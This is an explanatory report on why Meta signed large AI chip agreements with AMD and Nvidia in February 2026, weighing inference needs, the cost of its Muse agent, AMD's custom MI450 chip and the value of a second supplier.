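# Why Meta bought AMD chips in February 2026: inference and a second supplier

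## The AMD and Nvidia agreements of February 2026

In February 2026 Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced two large purchases of hardware for artificial intelligence (AI), one week apart. On 17 February it agreed to deploy millions of processors from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and already a major supplier to Meta. On 24 February it agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of processors from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a smaller rival. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, presented the AMD deal as a way to "deploy efficient inference compute and deliver personal superintelligence", and as a step toward a more diverse supply of compute (computing capacity). These reasons are separate, because Meta could want to buy from more companies whether or not it used the chips for inference.

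### Training, inference and GPUs

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training computes these numbers from data, and inference then runs the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. NVIDIA's *What's the Difference Between Deep Learning Training and Inference?* compares training to going to school and inference to starting a job afterward.

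Training a model eventually ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, and every request adds to the cost. Meta does a great deal of both, for two different kinds of model. It runs chatbots and assistants, and it runs ranking and recommendation models, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each user sees. Both kinds need training, and picking someone's next video is inference just as answering a chatbot question is, so knowing that a chip is for inference isn't enough to know which of Meta's products it will serve.

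Both jobs run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that Nvidia first sold for video games (Chapman, 2026, *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*). A GPU does many calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic inside AI models. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary server, is better suited to routine tasks that run in sequence. AI data centers also need CPUs to prepare data and coordinate the GPUs, and both February agreements include CPUs.

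Chip designers can make a GPU better suited to training or to inference, for instance by giving it more fast memory. But the owner can generally switch it between the two, so an order for GPUs alone is weak evidence of how the buyer will use them.

### Why the AMD order is in gigawatts

An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical data-center CPU, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026). The chip turns that electricity into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. A site's power supply therefore limits how many chips it can run, and builders now state the size of a data center in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions of watts).

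The full AMD order is for six gigawatts. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026) and roughly the load of 800,000 American homes, by the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), so the full order would draw as much power as 4.8 million homes. The largest AI data center operating in November 2026 had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Hyperion, a Meta site still under construction, should reach about 1,632 megawatts in 2028, less than a third of the AMD order. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Zuckerberg has spoken of building tens of gigawatts in all, so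 the full AMD order would be only part of Meta's plans.

A gigawatt measures electrical power, and newer chips usually do more computing per watt, so the last gigawatt of a five-year order should contain more computing than the first. One gigawatt would run a million GPUs if each drew 1,000 watts and nothing else used power, but CPUs, networking and cooling reduce that number. Nvidia and Meta described their agreement in "millions" of processors and gave no figure in gigawatts, so readers cannot tell from the announcements alone which order is larger.

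### Personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg used the phrase "personal superintelligence" in both announcements. It comes from Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement he published on 30 July 2025. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, and Zuckerberg wrote that developing it "is now in sight", citing early signs of AI systems improving themselves. He gave no technical threshold and instead described an AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". It would help users create things, have adventures, be better friends and become the people they hope to be.

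Zuckerberg said Meta would give individuals the power of superintelligence to use as they chose. He contrasted this with the view, which he attributed to others in the industry, that it should be "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", with humanity living on a dole from the proceeds. He expected people to use it through personal devices, above all glasses that see and hear what the wearer does and interact with the wearer throughout the day. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about which systems it released openly.

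In the statement, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had the resources and expertise to build "the massive infrastructure required", but he did not mention chips, training or inference. His goal would require a lot of both training and inference. Someone must first train a model capable enough to be called superintelligence, and an assistant that accompanies billions of people all day would then need an enormous amount of inference. When Zuckerberg links a chip order to "personal superintelligence", he explains the ambition behind the spending but does not specify how Meta will use those particular chips.

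### The Nvidia agreement of 17 February

Meta and Nvidia announced a strategic partnership in which Meta would deploy millions of Nvidia processors over the next few years, including Blackwell GPUs, which were already on sale, and Rubin GPUs, which were not yet available. The millions include CPUs, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026). Meta already accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026).

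The server processors were the new part of the Nvidia agreement. Nvidia had introduced its Grace CPU as a companion to its GPUs, but Meta planned to run Grace in standalone computers without GPUs, and to add the next-generation Vera CPU from 2027. Nvidia said that no other company had yet deployed Grace this way (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-center computing unit, told Reuters that Grace could use half the power for some common tasks, such as running databases, and that Meta had already tried some of its workloads on Vera with promising results.

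That part of the agreement brought Nvidia into a business in which AMD was Meta's established supplier. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said a week later that AMD's EPYC processors ran most of the core services in Meta's data centers. At the same time, AMD was about to win a much larger share of Meta's spending on GPUs.

Meta also adopted Nvidia's Spectrum-X networking equipment across its data centers, along with an Nvidia security technology that lets WhatsApp offer AI features while keeping users' data confidential. Neither company disclosed a price. SiliconANGLE reported that analysts put the agreement's value in the tens of billions of dollars. Meta had told investors it planned to invest $135 billion in AI infrastructure that year.

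Meta (2026) said Nvidia's technology would support data centers built for "AI training and inference, as well as our core business". In the same post, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, mentioned both frontier research and recommendation systems for billions of users. Zuckerberg said Meta would build "leading-edge clusters" on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform "to deliver personal superintelligence to everyone in the world". A cluster is a large group of processors networked closely enough to work on one problem together. Companies need clusters to train big models, though they also use them for inference.

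### The AMD agreement of 24 February

The announced total was 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs, across several generations of chip. Meta wrote "up to 6GW" in its post on the deal, but AMD (2026) left "up to" out of the title of its release. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice of a major event that American companies must file with the securities regulator, AMD disclosed "a binding commitment" by Meta to buy the first gigawatt, but no such commitment for the other five.

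On AMD's conference call that morning, Evercore ISI analyst Mark Lipacis asked how firm the orders were and whether Meta could opt out. Su replied that the agreement covered 6 gigawatts over five years and that "the first gigawatt is committed". She did not say what would happen if Meta stopped after the first gigawatt.

The companies gave no total price for this agreement either. Su put AMD's revenue at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt and declined to be more specific, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). Chapman reported that the whole agreement could be worth more than $100 billion. Spread evenly, that would be about $17 billion per gigawatt, which is also a fair guess at the value of the part Meta must buy. AMD also granted Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each if Meta's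 purchases and AMD's share price reach set levels.

Shipments for the first gigawatt were to begin in the second half of 2026. The GPUs would be a custom variant of AMD's MI450 design, which the two companies had configured for Meta's workloads, and would run on ROCm, AMD's software layer for its GPUs. They would come in Helios racks, cabinets that join GPUs, CPUs and networking into one system. AMD and Meta had developed Helios through the Open Compute Project, where companies share hardware designs. The standard version holds 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processors, and costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026).

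Each rack also contains AMD's EPYC CPUs from the generation code-named Venice. Meta agreed to be a lead customer for Venice and its successor, Verano. A week after announcing its plans for standalone Grace processors, Meta was thus also enlarging its order for AMD's competing CPUs.

AMD was already supplying Meta before February. The new deal amended a purchase agreement from May 2023, and Su said on the call that Meta had installed millions of EPYC processors and "hundreds of megawatts" of two earlier Instinct generations, the MI300 and MI350. The first committed gigawatt alone is probably larger than all the AMD GPU capacity Meta had bought before, so an explanation of the deal has to account for that jump in scale more than for the choice of AMD.

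In late October 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of new Meta shares and AMD agreed to buy $1 billion. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) described the purchases as part of expanded chip partnerships. Su said at the time that Helios was "now running at Meta" (Dina, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, 28 October 2026). AMD had therefore begun to deliver within the period it had promised.

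### The wording on inference

In the announcements, the idea that Meta bought AMD's chips for inference rests on the first sentence of Zuckerberg's statement, which both companies published in identical form. He said that Meta was excited to work with AMD "to deploy efficient inference compute and deliver personal superintelligence". In the rest of the statement, he called the deal an important step "as we diversify our compute" and predicted that AMD would be "an important partner for many years to come".

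AMD's release uses the word "inference" only in that quotation. AMD summarized the deal there by saying that the partnership would speed up the "development and deployment of cutting-edge AI models". Most naturally read, this covers both training, which is part of developing a model, and inference, which is putting the model to use.

Meta's post uses the word "inference" only in the name of the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), a chip that Meta designs for itself. Meta described the purpose of the AMD hardware more broadly, as part of a "portfolio-based approach" with "diverse partners to support different workloads", and did not say which workloads would go to which partner. It never wrote that AMD would get inference and Nvidia would get training, though the post could be read that way. A week earlier, Meta had said the Nvidia hardware was for both, which counts against such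 a clean split.

In the body of its regulatory filing, AMD described the goods only as "certain AMD Instinct GPU products" and did not state their purpose. On the conference call, Su discussed inference mainly as a reason for rising CPU demand. She also said that AMD was testing the MI450 and Helios on "the latest inference and training workloads", and that the custom chip was for Meta's "highest volume workloads", which she did not name.

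Zuckerberg said that Meta would deploy inference compute with AMD, but not that it would use the AMD chips for nothing else, or that they were better at inference than Nvidia's. The word "efficient" suggests a comparison, but he gave no figure and named no rival. A chief executive's quotation in a press release is also weak evidence, because it is written to present a deal attractively, and Meta closed its post with the customary warning against relying on such statements as predictions. Still, Zuckerberg presumably chose the word "inference" with some care. He had not used it about Nvidia the week before, and inference is the only specific use for the AMD chips that either company named.

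The purchase has three main explanations. AMD's chips may suit inference particularly well. Meta may want several suppliers, regardless of what work their chips do. Or AMD may have won the order by paying for it with its own shares. All three could be partly true, and weighing them requires asking whether the AMD capacity is really for inference and whether Meta now depends less on Nvidia.

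## The view that AMD's chips suit the work of running models

The argument that Meta chose AMD for inference is mostly about memory. When a large language model (the kind behind chatbots) writes an answer, the GPU spends most of its time fetching data from memory rather than calculating. A chip with plenty of fast memory can therefore be good value for inference even if a rival does more arithmetic per second.

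### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it processes a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the user's prompt. The GPU has the whole prompt from the start, so it can work on thousands of tokens together. It fetches each of the model's parameters, or weights, and applies it to all those tokens before moving on. The speed of prefill therefore depends on how fast the GPU can do arithmetic.

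In the second phase, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to finish one before starting the next. For every token, it rereads the weights and the stored context, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation so that the GPU doesn't have to recompute them. The GPU does very little arithmetic for the amount of data it reads, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate tokens.

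An illustrative GPU reads 20 terabytes (TB) a second from memory and performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. It runs a model with 50 billion weights of one byte each, or 50 gigabytes (GB), and each token takes about two operations per weight. Reading all the weights once takes 2.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt takes 100 milliseconds, 40 times as long as reading the weights. When the GPU writes one token for one user, the arithmetic takes 0.01 milliseconds, and reading the weights takes 250 times as long.

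Training is more like prefill than decode, because the GPU already has the text the model is learning from and can process many tokens at once. A company buying chips for training would look first at arithmetic speed and the links between GPUs, while one that expected to spend most of its computing time on decode would look first at memory.

### How many users can share a GPU

Operators make decode affordable by serving many users together. The GPU reads the weights once per step and produces one token for each user, but every user adds a stored context that it must also read. Suppose each context takes 5 GB and the other figures stay the same. With N users, the GPU reads 50 + 5N GB per step, so its total output in tokens per second is:

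20,000 × N ÷ (50 + 5N)

| Users | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 GB | 364 | 364 |
| 20 | 150 GB | 133 | about 2,670 |
| 76 | 430 GB | 47 | about 3,530 |

The last row shows a full GPU. A standard Helios rack has about 430 GB of memory per GPU, which leaves room for 76 contexts alongside the model's weights. The other inputs are round numbers for illustration, and Meta's real models will differ.

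Going from one user to 20 multiplies the total output by more than seven. Going from 20 to 76 adds only another third and cuts the speed of each user's answer to about a third. An operator can thus choose between lower cost per answer and faster answers on the same GPU. Someone talking to smart glasses would notice a slow answer, but someone who has asked an assistant to plan a trip by the evening probably wouldn't.

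Doubling the memory speed doubles every figure in the two right-hand columns. Adding memory only allows more users, and in this example the total can never pass 4,000 tokens a second, however many users fit. A GPU with the same speed and a third less memory would hold 47 users and produce about 3,300 tokens a second, so the larger memory raises output by only 7%.

The gain is far greater when the weights fill most of the memory. If the model took up 250 GB, the larger GPU would hold 36 users and the smaller one only seven, and the larger would produce 3.4 times as many tokens. But operators usually spread a big model over many linked GPUs, so each holds only a slice of the weights and much of the difference disappears. Large memory therefore helps with inference, but how much it helps depends on the model and how the operator spreads it across GPUs.

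### From one GPU to a billion people

Zuckerberg wants to give everyone a personal AI. If a billion people each received 10,000 tokens a day, which is a heavy day's chatting, Meta would have to produce about 116 million tokens a second. At the full GPU's rate of 3,530 tokens a second, that would take roughly 33,000 GPUs under perfectly steady load. They would fill about 460 Helios racks and, at 1,000 watts each, draw 33 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, a small fraction of the first gigawatt alone.

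An agent uses far more, because it generates text at every step of a task, for example as it opens web pages, reads them and decides what to do next. If each of the billion people had an agent that generated a million tokens a day, Meta would need about 3.3 million GPUs. On the same assumptions, those GPUs would draw 3.3 gigawatts, more than half the power of the full AMD order. They would fill about 45,000 racks and cost over $200 billion at the reported price of at least $5 million per rack.

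So chatbots alone would not come close to justifying six gigawatts for language-model inference, but agents used on a huge scale could.

The calculation ignores prefill, which matters for agents because they read much more than they write. It also assumes that the model is fairly small, that people use the service evenly through the day and night, that no GPU ever breaks down or sits idle, and that memory always runs at full speed. Correcting any of these would raise the number of GPUs. It also leaves out techniques that would lower the number. Engineers can compress the weights and the stored context, let requests that begin with the same text share one stored context, or use a small model to draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single step. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

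### Muse, Meta's own agent

Meta's Muse, launched in the United States and Canada in September 2026, creates this kind of demand. In *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*, 孙 (2026) describes it as a personal agent that operates web pages, handles email and books travel. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but asks for confirmation before sending an email or making a payment.

On Meta's earnings call of 21 October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped*, 2026). About a quarter of them used Muse on any given day, according to a Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). That makes about 2.5 million daily users, which is within the range of 1.8 million to 2.7 million that three data firms had given earlier in the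 month, according to 董's *用户增速骤降62%，摩根士丹利测算Muse每用户月成本最高130美元*, so Zuckerberg's figures look sound.

Zuckerberg also told investors that Muse took a lot of compute to run. 孙 reported that he gave this as one reason Meta had not yet released it worldwide. Meta expects to cut the compute cost of each unit of service by more than 90% within a year by using capacity that is idle at quiet times, switching to more efficient models and improving how it runs inference. It is also building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people within the next few years.

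These remarks are good evidence that Meta needs inference compute and that cost per token matters to it. They came eight months after the AMD deal, but the plan for Muse may be about as old as the deal. According to 东方财富网, Zuckerberg said on the call that Muse took about eight months to go from an idea on a whiteboard to a finished product. Counting back from September puts the start around January 2026, a few weeks before Meta signed with AMD.

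Muse's present size is harder to reconcile with a shortage of GPUs. The illustrative calculation gives about 8,200 GPUs for 2.5 million daily users receiving a million tokens each, which is very few for a company that was already running hundreds of megawatts of AMD GPUs alone. Either serving a Muse user takes much more computing power than the calculation assumes, or Meta has committed most of its GPUs to other work, or both.

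Muse's allowances suggest that individual users can be very expensive. According to 董, the free version includes 100 million tokens a week, and the $20 and $100 monthly plans include 500 million and 3 billion. A free user who consumed a quarter of the allowance would use about 3.6 million tokens a day. This figure cannot simply replace the million tokens in the calculation above, because such allowances usually count the text a model reads as well as what it writes, and reading is cheaper per token. But it does suggest that a million is a reasonable guess, and perhaps a low one.

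Morgan Stanley estimated that Muse costs Meta between $3 and $130 per user each month, depending mainly on how many tokens the person uses. According to 李 in *发布23天引爆消费级Agent！大摩深度解读“Muse 6大焦点问题*, the bank's central figure of $37 assumes that users consume 25% of their weekly allowance. At that rate, a user costs about $445 a year, while Meta earns about $70 a year from its average user worldwide. A billion users would cost $445 billion a year, far more than Meta's revenue, which was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cutting the cost tenfold would bring it to about $45 per user a year, less than Meta earns from the average user.

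If Morgan Stanley's estimate is even roughly right, Meta cannot offer Muse to everyone without much cheaper inference, and Zuckerberg's use of the word "efficient" in February makes sense. But the estimate may be too high. Morgan Stanley assumes that Meta rents all of its CPU capacity at Amazon's full on-demand cloud price, and Meta owns much of its equipment.

GPUs account for only part of the cost of running Muse. Each user also gets a virtual machine, a private computer simulated on Meta's servers, where the agent uses CPUs to run its browser and code. 李 reported Morgan Stanley's estimate that the CPU capacity Meta was buying in 2026 could run about 321 million of these machines at once. A billion daily users, each active for three hours, would need about 300 million at peak times, including a reserve. If that estimate is right, Meta has enough CPUs on order, and any compute shortage must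 be mainly in GPUs for inference.

However, AMD's confirmed role in Muse is supplying CPUs. According to 孙, AMD said in October that its EPYC processors powered the dedicated cloud computers for Muse users, and that its GPUs were used for model training, ranking and recommendation. Muse is therefore a good reason for Meta to want more inference hardware, but it doesn't prove that Meta will use the AMD GPUs for inference.

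Muse may also fall short of a billion people. 董 cited data from TickerTrends, a firm that tracks app use, showing that Muse was adding about 198,000 daily users each day in mid-September but only 74,000 in early October. Two weeks later Zuckerberg still described growth as strong, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). A month of use is weak evidence of demand in 2031, when the AMD agreement is due to end, and Meta had to commit to the first gigawatt before Muse had any users.

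Meta has other uses for inference if Muse disappoints. Meta (2026) told investors in the summer that daily users of its older assistant, Meta AI, rose by 60% after the company rebuilt it around a model called Muse Spark. Meta also sells other companies access to its models. Zuckerberg argued in October that training is a large fixed cost, so a company with a leading model should sell as much high-margin inference as it can. By this reasoning, inference should take up a growing share of Meta's compute. But Zuckerberg also saw an advantage in having compute that could serve many different needs, which suggests that he wants to be free to move chips between jobs.

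### The custom MI450

The custom GPU is the most specific evidence that Meta wanted AMD's hardware for a particular job. Su said on AMD's February call that no single chip is best for everything, "especially when you look across training and inference and big models and small models". So the two companies designed the chip around Meta's future workloads, above all its "highest volume workloads".

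AMD can customize its large processors fairly cheaply because it builds them from chiplets, small pieces of silicon joined in one package. Su said AMD could configure the same chiplets in different ways to vary a chip's performance. For Meta, AMD arranged them into a new variant of the MI450, its first custom GPU of this kind. The two companies also adapted the circuit board and the wider system.

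Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, added that the Meta chip needed no additional tape-out, which is when a designer sends a finished chip design to the factory. Tape-outs are slow and expensive for advanced chips. Hu called the chip "just another variant of MI450" and said the extra operating expense was minimal.

The same approach limits how specialized the chip can be, because AMD can't add new circuits for inference without a new tape-out. It can presumably change which chiplets go into the package and how many, how much memory sits beside them, and how fast each part runs. For decode, it would make sense to keep all the memory and remove some arithmetic units, saving money and power on hardware that would otherwise sit idle. AMD has not said that it did this.

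Su stressed that the custom chip is still a programmable GPU and that AMD was "not doing full ASIC", a chip built for one narrow task. She estimated that at least 95% of the software work would carry over between the custom chip and the rest of AMD's range, because both use the MI450 architecture. Meta can therefore use software that AMD writes for all its customers, and AMD can offer those customers the improvements it makes for Meta. Meta could also train models on these chips.

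The phrase "highest volume workloads" fits inference better than training, because a company trains a given model once or a few times but runs it for every request. But Meta's highest-volume work may well be ranking posts and advertisements for its daily users, who number 3.64 billion according to Veiga's report. Zuckerberg's phrase "efficient inference compute" would accurately describe a chip built for that work, though the chip would have little to do with personal superintelligence.

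AMD did not give the custom chip's memory size, memory speed, arithmetic performance or power use on the call or at its July product launch. It also did not say how the chip differs from the standard MI450 series. The memory size and speed would help most here, because if Meta had asked for more memory per unit of arithmetic than the standard chip has, that would be strong evidence that it had decode in mind.

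Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Futurum, made the fullest published case for the inference explanation two days after the deal, in *Will Meta’s Customization of AMD GPUs Empower Personal Agents?* (Burke, 2026). Burke thought the words "efficient inference compute" were deliberate, and that Meta saw AMD's chips as the better choice for particular workloads rather than as a general substitute for Nvidia's. Meta could then run each inference job on AMD's GPUs, Nvidia's GPUs or its own MTIA chips, whichever was cheapest. Burke added that Nvidia does not usually redesign its chips for one customer.

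Much of this rests on one sentence by Zuckerberg. Burke wrote that Zuckerberg had explicitly framed the deal as inference "rather than a training infrastructure expansion", but Zuckerberg did not mention training. Futurum discloses that it does or has done paid work for many technology companies, including those in the article, although Burke owns no shares in them.

After a briefing with management, apparently AMD's, Burke reported that latency was a primary concern and that AMD could adjust it through advanced packaging and changes to the chip's instruction set. The announcements don't include this information. Latency is the delay a user experiences, both before an answer begins and between its tokens. Concern about it points toward inference, because nobody is waiting for an individual answer during training. It would also suggest that Meta means to run its GPUs nearer the middle row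 of the table above than the last. The claim about packaging fits what Su and Hu said, but the claim about the instruction set is harder to reconcile with Hu's remark, since a GPU normally needs new silicon before it can carry out new kinds of instruction.

Burke also listed software as an open risk. He wrote that AMD's ROCm and the open-source tools around it still had to "close the performance gap with NVIDIA on inference-specific workloads". So even the analyst who argued most clearly that Meta had picked AMD for inference believed that AMD was behind Nvidia at it in February, at least in software. The case for AMD must then be that its chips were cheap enough to make up for the gap, or that Meta expected the gap to close.

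### AMD's claim of 30% more tokens per dollar

When AMD launched its Helios rack in July 2026, it claimed that Helios delivers "up to 30% more" inference tokens per dollar than the leading competitor (AMD, 2026). It credited the rack's computing performance, memory capacity and networking. The standard rack uses 18 Venice CPUs and Instinct MI455X GPUs, which are from the same series as Meta's custom chip.

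AMD compared Helios with the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack version of the Nvidia platform that Meta had also agreed to use, so the comparison is the right one for Meta's decision. AMD used Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available Chinese language model, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request. That mix is plausible for an agent, and it tests prefill as well as decode. AMD also combined results for several response speeds, so the figure does not reflect only the setting at which Helios does best.

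AMD calculated the figure of 30% more tokens per dollar itself, dividing its estimate of how many tokens each rack would produce by a projection of the rack's hourly rental cost. A Helios rack that was only as fast as Nvidia's would deliver 30% more tokens per dollar if it rented for 23% less. The figure therefore shows only that AMD expects its chip to be better value than Nvidia's, not that it is better at inference. Value may be what matters to a buyer like Meta. But Meta buys its racks rather than renting them, and it negotiated its own prices with both companies, so its real saving could be much larger or smaller than 30%.

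Electricity can limit Meta's data centers, as money can. If a data center has a fixed supply of electricity, the number of people it can serve depends on how many tokens it produces per watt, so a cheap rack that uses a lot of power could be a poor choice. AMD compared its rack with Nvidia's only in dollars.

AMD also claimed that the MI455X produces 34 times as many tokens as the MI355X, which belongs to one of the generations Meta was already using. This figure comes at least partly from measurement, on a different language model. It is much too large to come from faster memory alone, and probably depends on the response speeds that AMD chose. If the older chip can barely reach a given speed, it serves very few users at that speed, so the ratio becomes very large. The figure suggests that Meta had good reason to wait for the new generation before placing a large order, but it compares two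 AMD chips, so it could not help Meta choose between AMD and Nvidia.

Two other parts of the July launch cast doubt on the idea that Helios is a specialized inference machine. AMD described the rack as a system for "large-scale inference, frontier-model training and fine-tuning", and said its partners would use AMD hardware for both training and inference. It also announced a joint product with Cerebras, a company that makes unusually large AI chips, for services that need extremely fast responses. In that product, Cerebras provides very low latency and Helios provides high throughput, meaning a large total output. If latency was Meta's main concern, as Burke reported, the standard Helios rack was not AMD's best option for it, which may be partly why Meta wanted a custom version.

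Meta could not have relied on any of these figures when it signed. In February AMD had not yet sent samples to customers, and by late July Meta had only begun to test its workloads on Helios racks. Meta had to judge AMD by the planned design, its own part in shaping that design, and its experience with the MI300 and MI350.

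## The view that Meta wants several suppliers

Zuckerberg also presented the AMD deal as a way to diversify Meta's compute. If diversification was the main purpose, Meta chose AMD's chips mainly because Nvidia did not make them, and it could have wanted a large order even if they were no better at inference than Nvidia's, or slightly worse.

Meta presented the deal as part of Meta Compute, its initiative to expand its infrastructure. The initiative combines hardware from several outside companies with Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta expects this "portfolio approach" to make its infrastructure more resilient and flexible. It did not mention lower prices, but if it hoped to bargain with Nvidia, it would have little reason to say so publicly.

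Meta was already using AMD's GPUs, though, so the wish for several suppliers explains the February deal only if Meta thought a small second source was not enough.

### What Meta gains from a second supplier

The most obvious benefit of having several suppliers is more chips. Nvidia can deliver only as many GPUs as its manufacturers can make, and every large AI company wants them. *Meta to roll out custom AI chips in September* (The News International, 2026) describes an internal memo, which Reuters reviewed, showing that Meta planned to reach 14 gigawatts of computing power in 2027. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this would roughly double its capacity. Meta would have to add several gigawatts in about a year, so it has good reason to order from every supplier that can deliver. It also needs sites with enough power and cooling, and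 software that can use whichever chips arrive.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Meta, and all four need high-bandwidth memory from the same few manufacturers, so Meta's suppliers are not fully independent of one another. If TSMC or the memory makers are the bottleneck, Meta's order with AMD won't add much to the world's supply of AI chips. It can still get Meta a larger share of that supply, because AMD has its own allocation of factory capacity, which Meta can now draw on as well as Nvidia's.

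A second supplier also protects Meta if the first is late. Suppose each supplier has a 20% chance of being six months late. If Meta buys everything from one, there is a 20% chance that its whole expansion is late. If it splits the order equally and the delays are unrelated, there is only a 4% chance that everything is late and a 32% chance that half is. On average a fifth of the equipment is late either way, but splitting the order makes it more likely that some chips arrive on time, and Meta can use those for its most valuable work.

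A second supplier helps with delays only if Meta's most important programs already run well on both kinds of chip and the two suppliers' delays are unrelated. A problem at TSMC, however, could hold up both. AMD was also a risk in February, because Helios was its first rack-scale AI system and had not yet shipped.

The remaining benefit is a better price from Nvidia. Suppose the two companies' hardware performs equally well, AMD charges $17 billion per gigawatt, and Meta would have to make a one-time investment of $2 billion in software and testing to move its work to AMD. On a one-gigawatt order, Nvidia could charge almost $19 billion before AMD became cheaper. On a six-gigawatt order, it could charge only about $17.3 billion per gigawatt, because Meta would spread the $2 billion over more chips. Once Meta has spent the $2 billion, Nvidia has to come down to $17 billion even on a small order.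 Buying a first gigawatt from AMD therefore also strengthens Meta's position in later negotiations.

However, a buyer's threat to leave has little force when the seller can easily find other buyers. Meta accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, which is a lot to lose in a normal market but not when other companies are waiting for the same chips. As late as December 2026, 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026) described the supply of AI computing as tight. The shortage makes extra supply valuable to Meta, but it also weakens Meta's bargaining position on price. Meta may still be able to bargain over delivery dates and early access to new chips, and over price if the shortage ends before its agreements do.

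Having several suppliers also protects Meta against delays and lets it credibly threaten to leave one of them only if it can use one company's chips in place of another's. Meta wrote in February that its partners would "support different workloads", and the more strictly it divides the work between them, the less it gains from having several. If it used Nvidia's chips only for training and AMD's only for inference, AMD could not make up for a late delivery from Nvidia, and Nvidia would know that Meta could not train its models elsewhere.

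### Two agreements in one week

Meta signed an agreement with Nvidia a week before the AMD deal, which suggests that it wanted to buy from both companies rather than replace Nvidia. Over the next two months Meta also reportedly rented chips from Google, announced four chips of its own, extended its partnership with Broadcom and rented processors from Amazon.

The order of the two announcements shows that the Nvidia agreement did not bind Meta to Nvidia alone, and that Meta still wanted up to 6 gigawatts from AMD after securing millions of Nvidia processors. It is little help in judging whether Meta used AMD's offer to get better terms from Nvidia. If Meta did, it must have done so before 17 February, while the AMD deal was still private. That is plausible, because Meta and AMD could not have configured a custom GPU and negotiated a five-year agreement in a week. But without published prices,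 outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia gave a discount.

Nvidia also had reason to worry about losing Meta's business three months before Meta signed with AMD. *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google's chips* describes a November 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Meta was discussing buying billions of dollars' worth of Google's chips for use in its own data centers from 2027. Nvidia's shares fell more than 4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026).

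Quartz's *Meta just signed a massive AMD chip deal* (2026), published the day after the deal, states the bargaining view most clearly. Quartz wrote that Meta was "buying itself options" and that the deal was, in practice, "a statement about leverage". It based this on Zuckerberg's word "diversify" and the sequence of deals, but both are as consistent with a simple need for more chips as with a plan to gain leverage.

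Others read the same events differently. Ben Bajarin, a chip analyst at Creative Strategies, told the Financial Times that the Nvidia agreement affirmed Nvidia's "soup-to-nuts strategy" of selling both CPUs and GPUs. On that reading, Meta was relying on Nvidia for more kinds of equipment while looking for alternatives. SiliconANGLE saw the Nvidia deal as a sign of trouble with Meta's own chips, citing a Financial Times report of "technical challenges". If so, Meta needed outside GPUs partly because its own chip team, one of its intended suppliers, was late.

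Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* instead describes large technology companies using their own chips for steady, high-volume inference and keeping GPUs, especially Nvidia's, for training. In that case, AMD's GPUs would compete for inference work with Meta's own chips at least as much as with Nvidia's GPUs.

### Meta's own chips

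Meta controls MTIA more directly than any other part of its chip portfolio. It designs the chips with Broadcom, an American chip company, and TSMC makes them. By March 2026 Meta had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, mainly to run the models that rank posts and advertisements.

On 11 March 2026, two weeks after the AMD deal, Meta described four newer generations of its MTIA chips in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). It planned to release a new chip about every six months, much faster than usual. It can do this because it builds the chips from chiplets that it can upgrade separately. The specifications below come from Tom's Hardware, and the 2027 dates are the ones Meta gave in September.

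| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training ranking models | General | Generative AI inference | Generative AI inference |
| Status or planned deployment | In use by March 2026 | Lab tests finished by March 2026 | First half of 2027 | End of 2027 |
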